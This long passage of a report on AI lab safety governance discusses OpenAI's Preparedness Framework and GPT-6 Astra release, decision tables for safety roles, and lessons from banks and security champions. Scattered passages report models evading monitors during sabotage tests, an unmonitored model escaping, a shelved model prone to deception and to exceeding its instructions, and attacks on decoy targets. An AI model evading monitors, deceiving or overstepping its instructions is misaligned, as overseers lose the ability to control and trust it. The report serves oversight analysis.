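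A made-up example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose Meta launches 1,000 features a year and automates the review of 900. If the system wrongly treats 2% of those as low-risk, 18 risky features launch without any human review. But the human reviewers would have 100 features to examine instead of 1,000, so the same number of them could spend ten times as long on each. They might well catch more than 18 problems they would previously have missed. This benefit depends on Meta keeping the reviewers, and in October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation replaced manual reviews.

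Public reporting on Meta shows fairly clearly who carries out the assessments and who can delay a launch. It is much less clear whom the remaining reviewers report to, or who would notice that a feature poses moderate risks to both privacy and children. Outsiders learned about the plan mainly because somebody gave the documents to journalists. The 90% is a planned maximum, which may differ from the share Meta actually automated.

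### Earlier cases at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them into product groups and left about seven, and in March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the rest. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. The remaining seven had told Platformer that they found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. A review in late 2022 that checked only whether the team still existed would therefore have missed most of the loss.

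Google's case is closer to a transfer. In January 2024, Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the company's published AI principles, and moving most of its members to the trust and safety division. The reviewers stayed outside the product teams, but they got new managers and now did their reviews within a division that had many other duties.

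### How far the companies' reasons go

The companies have real reasons for these changes. Chen wrote in his July memo that OpenAI was training models much more often and that release cycles had "come down greatly", which made safety work harder to coordinate. If a model goes from training to launch in six weeks, a separate team that first sees it in week five can do little except approve it or cause a crisis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, similarly argued for "deeper integration" between research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The research on bank supervision supports part of this argument, because banks took more risks after their supervisors moved further away.

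Expertise is a good reason to divide the work by subject. Someone who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work is unlikely to be as good at judging attack code, and both fields move too quickly for one generalist to keep up. Part of Meta's case for automation is that reviewers who spend time on trivial menu changes have less time for features aimed at teenagers.

But these reasons don't justify every part of the changes. Safety staff can join design meetings in the first week without sharing a manager with the researchers. Subject leads can work alongside a head of preparedness who compares their results, as OpenAI had until the summer of 2026. Meta could automate routine reviews and still let its risk staff, instead of the product team, choose which projects need a closer look. Short release cycles can be a reason for more independence, because a tester who disagrees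 with the research executives has less time to appeal to anyone above them before the model ships.

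## Recording who owns, challenges and decides

Both before and after OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation, it was unclear who could delay a release. A company can settle that question in advance by writing a decision table. Each row is a safety decision, and the columns list the risk owner, the challenger, the decider, and who can appeal the decision and to whom.

Most AI developers need at least five rows: setting a threshold (the level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards), judging whether a test result crosses it, accepting a safeguard as good enough, releasing a model, and pausing training. A single row for "safety" is not enough, because the right person to make one of these decisions may be the wrong person to make another. In the earlier example, the chief executive settles the dispute over the biologist's findings, and a few days' wait does no harm. But if a model starts attacking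 another company's computers during training, an engineer on call should be able to stop the run without asking the chief executive first. The table can name someone more senior to decide whether to restart it.

Each box should contain a person's name and post, not a department. The appeal box also needs a deadline and a rule about what happens in the meantime. A biologist who has two days to appeal to the board gains little if the company can ship the model on the first day.

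### OpenAI's rules for a high-risk release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because it was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out OpenAI's review process. Staff test a model and compile a report on its capabilities for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more tests. If the model has crossed one, the group also receives a report on the safeguards, including how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, more testing or better safeguards.

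"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The following table applies these rules to Astra.

| Decision | Owner | Challenger | Decider | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the Critical threshold | Not named | Safety Advisory Group | The group approves the threat model; leadership approves changes to the framework | Board |
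| Judging whether Astra crossed it | Not named | Outside experts, if the group wants them | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, then the board |
| Accepting the safeguards | Not named | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board |
| Releasing Astra | Leadership, which accepts the remaining risk | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board or its safety committee |
| Pausing training | Not named | Safety Advisory Group, which can request deeper tests | Leadership; on-call staff can stop individual jobs | Board |

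The last column's heading had to change because the framework gives the Safety Advisory Group no right to take a rejected recommendation to the board, even though the board can overturn a decision. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but leadership doesn't breach it by rejecting the group's advice.

The group's own position is fairly weak. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason to keep leadership happy. Leadership also chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The group has no ability to "filibuster", because leadership can decide without it. This rule is sensible, since the group could otherwise block a release by never meeting, but it also limits the group's power. The framework doesn't bar people who build models from being members.

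The nearly empty owner column is a separate problem. OpenAI writes throughout that "we" compile reports and choose safeguards. The company presumably knows who does this work, but an outsider can't tell who would be accountable if a safeguard failed.

Thresholds should have their own row because a small change in one can remove the need for every later decision. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count only under the second. OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more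 protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. This decision particularly needs a challenger because the company would gain commercially from the change.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by 18 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold and announced that it was rewriting the framework. The existing rule required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of its development. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in certain training after the Hugging Face attack, followed by smaller-scale work under stricter controls. The company held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August.

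Whether this satisfied the rule depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI did not formally find that Astra was Critical until 1 September. But in its governance framework, OpenAI describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, and under that practice the halt would have applied in August. The stricter controls might have been the safeguards the rule required, but OpenAI's account doesn't identify the person who had to decide that they were.

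On 1 September, OpenAI also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Astra had refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks in one test set, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as separate filters, backed up those refusals. The framework requires a pass mark for each safeguard, but OpenAI didn't publish one with the result, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% passed easily or was disputed. A new round of attacks on the safeguards was still under way.

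OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. It also reported that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. Reasonable people could weigh those findings differently, and under the framework leadership was responsible for weighing them. Neither of OpenAI's two statements that week mentions the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or any review by the board's committee.

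The table should date each judgement, as one test result illustrates. OpenAI had placed decoy targets in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training and to expand the warning that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability. The decider may have known all this when Astra was released on 3 September, and a dated entry with the challenger's caveats would show whether they did.

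The Hugging Face attack also showed that the five rows omit the decision that a model does not need a safeguard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether a model is covered, but only if someone raises them. A sixth row for this decision would make someone responsible for checking whether a safeguard is needed. It would also record who decided against the extra computing, which Constantin reports is about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

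Later in September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

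This is the best evidence that safety findings could still stop a launch after OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive. It is weaker evidence of independent challenge, because it isn't known whether Jain's staff had to overcome objections. The builders may have disliked the model as much as the testers did. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

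OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. For training decisions too, the owner would then have to justify continuing, whereas under a pause rule the challenger has to justify stopping. The table would still need the name of whoever judges the documentation.

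### What the board's committee can do

Accounts of the Safety and Security Committee's power differ. Under the framework, the committee reviews decisions and the board can reverse them. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story that draws on TechCrunch, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. When Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the terms let the committee halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds.

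Being able to halt releases is still different from having to approve them, because a committee that can only halt releases has to learn of a problem in time. The committee's role in OpenAI's published rules looks more like a power to halt, so the table lists the committee in the last column and leadership as the decider.

There is little evidence of how the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays, but declined to say whether it had halted a release. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the 2026 safety incidents when Astra came out.

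The committee's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. He helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, left in 2021, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten human control. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment gives the committee a member who can question a technical report in detail, but it doesn't change who writes the reports.

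### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. On paper, the officer therefore has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only recommend. Internal teams comment on the reports, mainly to improve later assessments and only in some circumstances to inform the current decision. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, added regular public risk reports and outside review of some of them.

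Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust can elect a majority of the board, which gives the board a source of directors that the chief executive doesn't control. The responsible scaling officer is less independent. Jared Kaplan, who was given the post in October 2024, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He knew enough to find faults in a safety report, but he had also helped lead the research that produced the models.

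Google DeepMind relies on councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dangerous capabilities go to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. A model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after one of these bodies finds the argument for its safety adequate. A revision in September 2025 extended such reviews to some large deployments inside the company. But an outsider can't tell which council decides on a given model, or what happens if two disagree. Co-founder Shane Legg, then chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, so Google DeepMind also had a senior scientist helping to check the company's research.

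### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is closer to a blank decision table than any of these company documents. Its safety and security chapter separates four duties. Risk owners manage the risks from a model, including the response to serious incidents. A second group supports the owners and monitors how they manage those risks. A third oversees the whole process, and a fourth provides assurance, meaning it gives the board or a similar body evidence that the process works.

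The code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or of product, own that risk. At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. A board committee or another independent body handles oversight, and someone such as the head of internal audit handles assurance. The drafters thus supported both ownership by builders and a separate challenger.

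By that standard, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, would be an awkward choice as the monitoring executive if she runs research that creates the risk. OpenAI could give the duty to someone else. Its public summary for the code doesn't show who has the duty, because it assigns responsibility to companies within the group. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance in the EU, and its board is responsible for oversight. The summary also lists the head of preparedness among those who can propose changes to the document, although the last known head left the post in the summer of 2026.

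The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act classifies as having systemic risk. The act binds these providers whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. The act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later. Signatories are therefore expected to follow the code's allocation of duties, but a company can still use a different arrangement if it can defend it.

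### Schuett's proposal for AI companies

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, had already described a similar division in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), which applies the banks' three lines model to AI developers. Researchers, product developers and their managers own the risks, while risk and compliance specialists and internal auditors have much the same roles as in banks. Schuett argued that the model could reveal risks nobody was covering, make risk management more effective and help boards oversee executives.

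The argument about boards is the strongest for AI labs. Directors meet occasionally and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Schuett developed the point in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) and proposed auditors who report directly to the board and could also hear from whistleblowers. The directors could then learn of the biologist's report from someone outside management, even if it never reached the chief executive.

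Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last limit may be the most serious, because few auditors can tell a good test of a model's hacking ability from a bad one. The case for using the three lines in AI labs also rests mostly on reasoning, because there is little evidence from companies that already use them.

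### Faults to look for in the table

The easiest fault to find is one person in two columns. When OpenAI's safety committee started in May 2024, its leaders included Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. He therefore helped to oversee his own decisions until he left the committee that September. The same person can sometimes own and decide without much harm, as when a team fixes a minor fault in its own filter. It is worse if the challenger is also the owner or the decider, because the row then has no independent challenger. The fault can also appear after the company has written the table. The framework would allow OpenAI's chief executive to designate the head of research to decide on a release, and a builder would then be choosing whether to accept the group's advice.

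A challenger who only advises is harder to assess. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, and Anthropic's internal reviewers mostly do the same. Advice can be enough when the decider is receptive, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The table can't show whether the decider is receptive, but the company can keep a second list of each recommendation, the decider's answer and the reason. If leadership has accepted all of the last 40 recommendations, the group may be very persuasive, or it may have learned to recommend only what leadership wants. A few rejected recommendations with written reasons would be more reassuring.

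A record can name different people as owner, challenger and decider even though the chief executive appointed all of them except the directors. OpenAI comes close to this. Leadership picks the Safety Advisory Group, and the framework has the board's committee require its reports and information from leadership. Even an expert, independent committee that was willing to halt a release might not hear about the disagreement that would have led it to do so. A director can check for this problem by asking when the committee last spoke to a tester without an executive in the room, and what the tester said.

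## Choosing which safety duties builders should hold

Every row of a decision table needs a risk owner, and for most rows the best choice is a builder. In the earlier example, the head of the model team controls the budget, the engineers and the schedule, so she can have a weak filter rebuilt without asking another department. If the safety team owned the risk, it would have to persuade her to fix the filter. But owning a risk involves many smaller duties, from checking code to judging test results, and a company can give builders only some of them. British banks show what can happen when nobody is sure who holds which duty. Software companies have years of experience giving specific duties to builders.

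### Unclear responsibility in British banks

After the financial crisis and a scandal over the rigging of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a group of ten MPs and peers, spent about a year examining British banks. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that senior bankers had largely avoided responsibility for failures under their management. Some said they hadn't known what their staff were doing, and others used what the commission called the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", saying that everyone had taken part in the decision, so no individual was to blame. The commission recommended that banks assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work or sharing the decision with a committee.

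Banks had also mis-sold payment protection insurance, which is meant to cover a customer's loan repayments. According to the commission, executives had kept to their own narrow reading of the regulator's detailed rules, and banks appeared to have outsourced their responsibility to the regulator. A model team can likewise leave responsibility for safety to its testers. If the filter passes the biologist's tests, the engineers may stop looking for weaknesses, even if one engineer has thought of an attack he hasn't tried.

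The commission blamed the front line's carelessness on blurred responsibilities, not on having separate risk departments. Sharing a duty between front-line staff and compliance staff (who check that a bank follows the rules) "risks absolving the front line from responsibility for risk", it wrote. The checkers also lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in the revenue. The commission therefore wanted every individual in a bank to be responsible for following the rules, but it also wanted to keep the three lines separate and give the checkers more authority.

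The report warns that compliance staff who help develop a product may find it harder to check that product independently later. It also warns that risk staff become less independent if the front line helps assess their performance, although the commission approved of risk staff helping to assess the front line. By that reasoning, the biologist could help appraise the head of the model team, but she shouldn't help appraise him.

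The commission worked mainly from testimony and the histories of banks that had failed their customers. It did not compare them with banks that had clearer responsibilities. Its report is good evidence that unclear ownership lets people avoid blame, but weaker evidence that naming an owner makes that person more careful.

### What security champions do

Many software companies have a central group of security specialists who set standards and run the company's security work. Some also have security champions, members of ordinary software teams who take on security duties alongside their usual jobs. Champions work for the product manager, while the specialists work for the head of security.

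Companies sometimes choose one or two security champions in each product group, and sometimes choose them by technology or region, according to Black Duck, a software security company. Synopsys, which has published guidance on these programmes, recommends people who have worked as developers inside the company. Managers can nominate them, but Synopsys prefers to recruit developers who have already started learning about security on their own. This should produce keen champions, but teams where nobody cares about security may end up without one, and they probably need one most.

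In *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services*, a 2021 study of practitioners' experience, three participants described senior programmers who train as champions and become the first person their colleagues ask about security. Champions review code for security faults, use defensive programming (writing code that handles unexpected input safely), and keep in touch with the central security team. One participant said the basic training lasts only a few days, although champions have to keep learning afterwards.

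A few days of training is enough for someone who mainly needs to recognise common mistakes and know whom to ask about the rest. Champions can also lead threat modelling, in which a team works out, before building a system, how an attacker might misuse it. On a model team, a champion might ask in the first week whether somebody could get past the planned filter by splitting a dangerous question into harmless pieces. The engineers could then design against that attack, instead of hearing about it from the biologist shortly before the release.

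The study of financial firms listed as an advantage that other developers can concentrate on features once their team has a champion. This could recreate the banks' problem on a smaller scale, with developers leaving security to the champion as bankers left risk to compliance. The head of the team should therefore remain the risk owner, and the champion should help her and her engineers meet that responsibility.

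Champions also need to know the limits of their knowledge and when to seek guidance from the security team. Some speakers stressed this in the industry webinars analysed in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022). Speakers also described developers who were unwilling to take ownership of security, and companies where it wasn't clear who owned it. Webinars provide more advice than evidence, because speakers tend to present what they recommend and have little reason to dwell on programmes that failed.

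### What the surveys measure

The most extensive data come from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a regular survey of what companies do to make their software secure. Security professionals interview each company and record which activities from a standard list it carries out. The latest edition, from Black Duck (2026), covers 111 organisations with about 223,700 developers. A champions programme existed at 55 of the organisations, but only 30 ran training and events for their champions, so at least 25 programmes did not include this activity.

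The same survey suggests that companies add champions to their other checks rather than replace those checks with them. Of the 111 organisations, 95 brought in outside penetration testers, who try to break into a system to find its weaknesses, so at least 39 of the 55 with champions also used outside testers. Engineering teams led the security analysis of a system's design at only 17 organisations, while the central group led design reviews at 36. Sixty-two organisations required a security sign-off before releasing software.

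Companies with champions do more security work overall. Information Security Buzz reported that in the 2025 edition, which covered 121 organisations, 90% of the highest-scoring fifth had a champions programme, compared with 32% of the lowest-scoring fifth. Synopsys reported that in the 2023 edition, companies with a programme scored 25% higher on average than those without.

These figures show only a correlation, and a company scores higher for doing more kinds of security work, whether or not its software has fewer flaws. The comparison is also slightly circular, because running a champions programme counts towards the score. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because about three of the 126 activities listed in Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) concern champions. If a company without champions carried out 40 activities, a 25% higher score would mean ten more.

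A likelier explanation is that companies with money and worried executives do more of everything, including appointing champions. Champions may also make other activities easier, as the survey's publishers believe, but interviews about what a company does can't separate the two explanations. More important for AI labs, every company in the survey must have a central security group, so the data contain no example of champions working without one. A lab that replaced its safety team with champions could not cite these results as support.

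Academic research has concentrated on how to create the security champion role. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature on setting up champions in agile teams, which build software in short cycles. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021) is a case study that proposes steps for establishing and maintaining them. This work is useful for setting up the role, but whether teams with champions ship fewer flaws is a separate question.

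A company could test that by giving champions to a randomly chosen half of its teams. After a year, the central group could attack every team's product in the same way, without knowing which teams had champions, and compare the results. The company shouldn't judge the effect by the number of flaws that teams report, since a good champion will probably raise that number by finding problems the team used to miss.

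### Time, authority and turnover

A champion has both feature work and safety reviews to do, and the team's managers usually care more about the feature work. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* notes that agile teams often don't give priority to security activities or don't see why they matter. Suppose a champion on the model team is supposed to review changes to the filter for six hours a week. When the team falls behind, her manager asks her to spend those hours on features until the launch. She then skips the reviews in the weeks when tired engineers are making the most changes. Protected time means her manager can't reassign those hours unless someone outside the team agrees.

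AI coding tools may make the shortage of time worse, because developers can produce more code while the champion still has the same six hours to review it. When the 2026 survey came out, Black Duck's chief executive, Jason Schmitt, warned that AI-generated code can look polished and still hide serious security flaws. Black Duck benefits from this concern because it sells tools for finding such flaws, but a reviewer who is short of time is likely to look less closely at code that seems professional. Some companies have responded by ranking where AI-written code is safe to use, which could help champions focus on the riskiest parts.

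Protected time doesn't give a champion any say over the deadline. She can tell the head of the model team that the filter isn't ready, but the head decides whether to wait. For most faults this is reasonable, because the owner of a risk has to be able to accept small risks. It becomes a problem when the fault is serious and the only person who has noticed it is a junior colleague whose next promotion depends on the launch. A champion needs to be able to take the concern to a specialist outside the team who will take over the argument.

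AI ethics staff have worked under similar conditions. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) is a qualitative study of people whose job was to put technology companies' ethical commitments into practice. The companies' policies had little connection with their practices, and the companies put products and product metrics first. The staff had no formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence. The researchers called them "ethics entrepreneurs" because each had to win support for the work across a company that gave them little help.

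The staff often took high personal risks by doing this, and the risks could be especially severe for people from marginalised backgrounds. A company in this position may appear to have made everyone responsible for ethics, but the risk of raising a problem falls on whoever speaks up. The study describes how the workers experienced their jobs and can't show how common such treatment is. Ethics was also their main job, so they weren't champions in the software sense. But if people hired to raise objections find it this hard, a developer who does so for a few hours a week is unlikely to find it easier.

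Champions also change jobs. They are often ambitious and well informed, so they may be among the first to get offers from other teams, and when they leave, their team loses what they know about old faults and unfinished fixes. A written list of open problems that the central group can read prevents some of this loss. A deputy champion in each team would prevent more of it, but would require training twice as many people.

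### A staffing example

Suppose an AI company has 400 developers and appoints 20 of them as champions, each with 15% of their working time (six hours of a 40-hour week) set aside for safety duties. Together, the champions supply the equivalent of 20 × 0.15 = 3 full-time posts.

This is generous by the standards of the software industry. The companies in the 2023 BSIMM survey had about 7,500 champions and 3,600 central security staff for some 270,000 developers, or one champion for every 36 developers and one specialist for every 75. At those rates, the company would have 11 champions and five central specialists. (The average for champions includes companies that have none, so companies with a programme probably have more.)

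Each champion looks after 20 developers, knows their part of the system, and hears about a new feature before anyone has written it. Three extra specialists in the central group would supply the same number of hours as the champions combined, but they would have to cover all 400 developers and would learn of most features later.

The three posts don't include an independent reviewer. All 20 champions work for managers who want to ship, so the company has gained 120 hours a week of help from builders and no hours of challenge from anyone else. It may even lose some. Suppose it started with five specialists in its central safety team and decides, now that it has champions, that it needs only two:

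| | Before champions | Champions added | Champions added, safety team cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions, in full-time posts | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Central specialists | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Total posts | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Weekly hours from outside the building teams | 200 | 200 | 80 |

After the cut, the company can truthfully tell its board that it still has five safety posts and that 20 teams now have a champion, but the hours available for independent challenge have fallen by 60%. The two remaining specialists will also have less time to answer the champions' questions, which will probably make the champions less useful.

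The total is also easy to reduce. If deadlines cut the champions' safety work from six hours a week to two, their combined time falls from the equivalent of three posts to one, although the company still has 20 champions. If four champions leave and nobody replaces them, coverage falls by a fifth across the company, but the 80 developers on the affected teams lose it entirely.

The company could make reviews somewhat more independent by having champions review each other's teams. If each spent two of the six hours on another team's work, that would provide 40 hours a week, equal to one full-time post. A champion from the search team has no personal stake in the model team's launch and may ask questions that the model team's own engineers wouldn't. But if the same executive runs both teams and wants both products out on time, the champion is still not an independent challenger.

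### Microsoft's deputy security chiefs

Microsoft has placed much more senior people in its product divisions. In 2023, attackers associated with the Chinese government broke into its Exchange Online service and gained access to US government emails. According to TechRepublic, the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated the attack and concluded in April 2024 that it was preventable and that Microsoft's corporate culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

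Microsoft then appointed deputies to its chief information security officer (CISO), Igor Tsyganskiy. They cover all of its engineering divisions and its key security functions and together form a Cybersecurity Governance Council, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024). Thirteen people held these posts by September 2024. The deputies in product groups report directly to the CISO's office, according to GeekWire.

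Like champions, the deputies can hear about problems early, but the product division isn't supposed to control their careers. A deputy has far more standing than a developer with six spare hours, and can take a dispute to a security chief who doesn't run the product. An AI lab could copy this by giving each model team its own senior safety specialist who reports to the head of safety.

The deputies do more than challenge decisions, however. Microsoft made the council responsible for the company's overall cyber risk, defence and compliance, so a deputy may have to judge defences he or she helped design. Someone outside the division, such as an internal auditor or a separate testing team, still has to check the deputy's work.

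Microsoft also tried to change builders' incentives by making every employee accountable for core security requirements in performance reviews, according to Computer Weekly. This gives product managers a personal reason to care about security, without a champion having to persuade them. But requirements simple enough to apply to everyone can become a checklist, and a manager can meet all of them and still ship a product with a serious weakness that the list doesn't cover.

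There is more public evidence of Microsoft's effort than of its results. In April 2025, another *Securing our future* update (2025) reported that the company had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months to reducing security risks. That figure doesn't show how much the deputies contributed or whether attacks became less successful.

Placing full-time specialists with builders is also expensive. Dealers told Risk.net that embedding risk controllers in the first line had been costly and left that line top-heavy, according to *The three lines of defence*. Banks including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander revised their arrangements, some by adding intermediate lines of control and others by assigning staff by what they do rather than by department. For a small AI lab, a few part-time champions and a strong central team may be a better use of the same money.

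### Sorting the duties

Builders should hold a duty if it depends on daily knowledge of the system and someone else can catch their mistakes. They shouldn't hold it alone if they would gain from a lenient decision and nobody else would notice. For example, builders can review each other's code, because testers will later attack the finished product. But they shouldn't decide alone that a product needs no testing, because a wrong decision would remove the check that would have revealed it.

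On that basis, these duties suit builders, starting with those that fit best:

- Fixing faults and rebuilding safeguards, since builders control the code and the schedule.
- Giving colleagues first advice on safety, and passing on questions that need a specialist.
- Reviewing each other's changes to code, training data and filters.
- Threat modelling during design, with a specialist's help for unfamiliar dangers such as biological weapons.
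- Running routine tests after each change, provided that someone outside the team can see the results and repeat the tests.
- Watching for misuse after release, with serious incidents going to the safety team at the same time as to the builders' own managers.

These duties should go to people outside the building team, starting with those that builders could most nearly share:

- Choosing the final tests before a release. Builders can suggest attacks, but they shouldn't be able to remove any.
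- Comparing results across teams, which no single team is in a position to do.
- Investigating an incident that the team may have caused.
- Deciding that a project is low-risk and can skip a review.
- Granting exceptions to safety rules, especially close to a deadline.
- Setting the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and judging whether a model has crossed one.
- Making the final judgement that the safeguards on a high-risk model are good enough.

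## Deciding whom risk staff report to

Who manages the testers and reviewers outside the building team affects whether their objections reach anyone who can act on them. Risk staff can report to the head of the business they check, to a central risk chief, or to both. Those who report to both usually have a solid line to one manager, who sets their tasks, pay and promotion, and a dotted line to the other, who receives reports and can give advice.

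"He reports to both" therefore means little unless we know who writes his appraisal. Suppose the biologist from the earlier example has a solid line to the head of the model team and a dotted line to the head of safety. He sends the head of safety a monthly summary, but the head of the model team reads the draft first and decides his bonus. If the company swaps the lines, the head of the model team can no longer cut his pay for delaying her launch, though he can keep the same desk and go to the same meetings, and she can still complain that he is slow.

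| Who sets pay and appraisal | Dotted line | Main attraction | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business head | None | Builders get advice early | Disputes never leave the business |
| Business head | Risk chief | The centre gets some information cheaply | The business head filters what the centre hears |
| Risk chief | Business head | The reviewer stays close to the work and can disagree more safely | Builders may become guarded |
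| Risk chief | None | The reviewer owes the builders nothing | The reviewer learns about problems late |

### The risk officer at Wells Fargo

Risk staff at Wells Fargo reported primarily to the heads of their business units and secondarily to the bank's central risk managers. For years, pressure to meet sales goals led staff in its retail division, the Community Bank, to open accounts that customers hadn't asked for. After the scandal broke in September 2016, the bank's independent directors had lawyers conduct 100 interviews and search more than 35 million documents, and published the findings in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

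Claudia Russ Anderson was the Community Bank's risk officer from 2004 to 2016. For most of that time she reported to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division and was ultimately responsible for its sales goals. Anderson also had a secondary reporting line to the bank's chief operational risk officer and, from autumn 2013, to Michael Loughlin, the chief risk officer. According to the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), which the regulator has since set aside, her written objectives included providing "credible challenge" to the Community Bank's businesses, which meant challenging her own manager.

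The arrangement followed from a company motto, "run it like you own it". Senior managers thought that risk arose in the businesses and that the businesses should manage it. They credited this approach with bringing the bank through the 2008 crisis relatively unscathed. The approach was reasonable for bad loans, which cost a business money and show up in its financial results. But an account that a customer never wanted first counts as a sale, so the head of the business has much less reason to look for the problem.

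### What the central risk function could see and do

Loughlin couldn't order the Community Bank to change anything. The directors concluded that he was "essentially confined to attempting to cajole and persuade" its managers. He could also take a problem to the chief executive, the board, or the committee of senior managers that oversaw the bank's largest risks. He depended heavily on Anderson for information about the division.

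In September 2012, after a regional leader told him that the sales goals were unrealistic, he asked the Community Bank to explain them to the risk committee of senior managers. The presentation was full of jargon, contained few figures and didn't mention unauthorised accounts. Tolstedt then told the regional leader to stop talking to him. When he invited the division's head of human resources to discuss staff turnover, Tolstedt objected, and the committee didn't hear until June 2013 that about 42% of branch and call-centre staff had left in a year.

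Moving Anderson's dotted line to a more senior person helped a little. Loughlin told the directors' lawyers that Anderson became more open after autumn 2013, but never open enough. Before a committee meeting in April 2014, his deputies asked for a description of the problem's current state. Anderson wrote to a colleague that she was worried about including that in the slides because regulators would review them. At the meeting, Loughlin learned that the Community Bank had dismissed about 1,000 people over sales abuses in 2013, and the figure surprised him.

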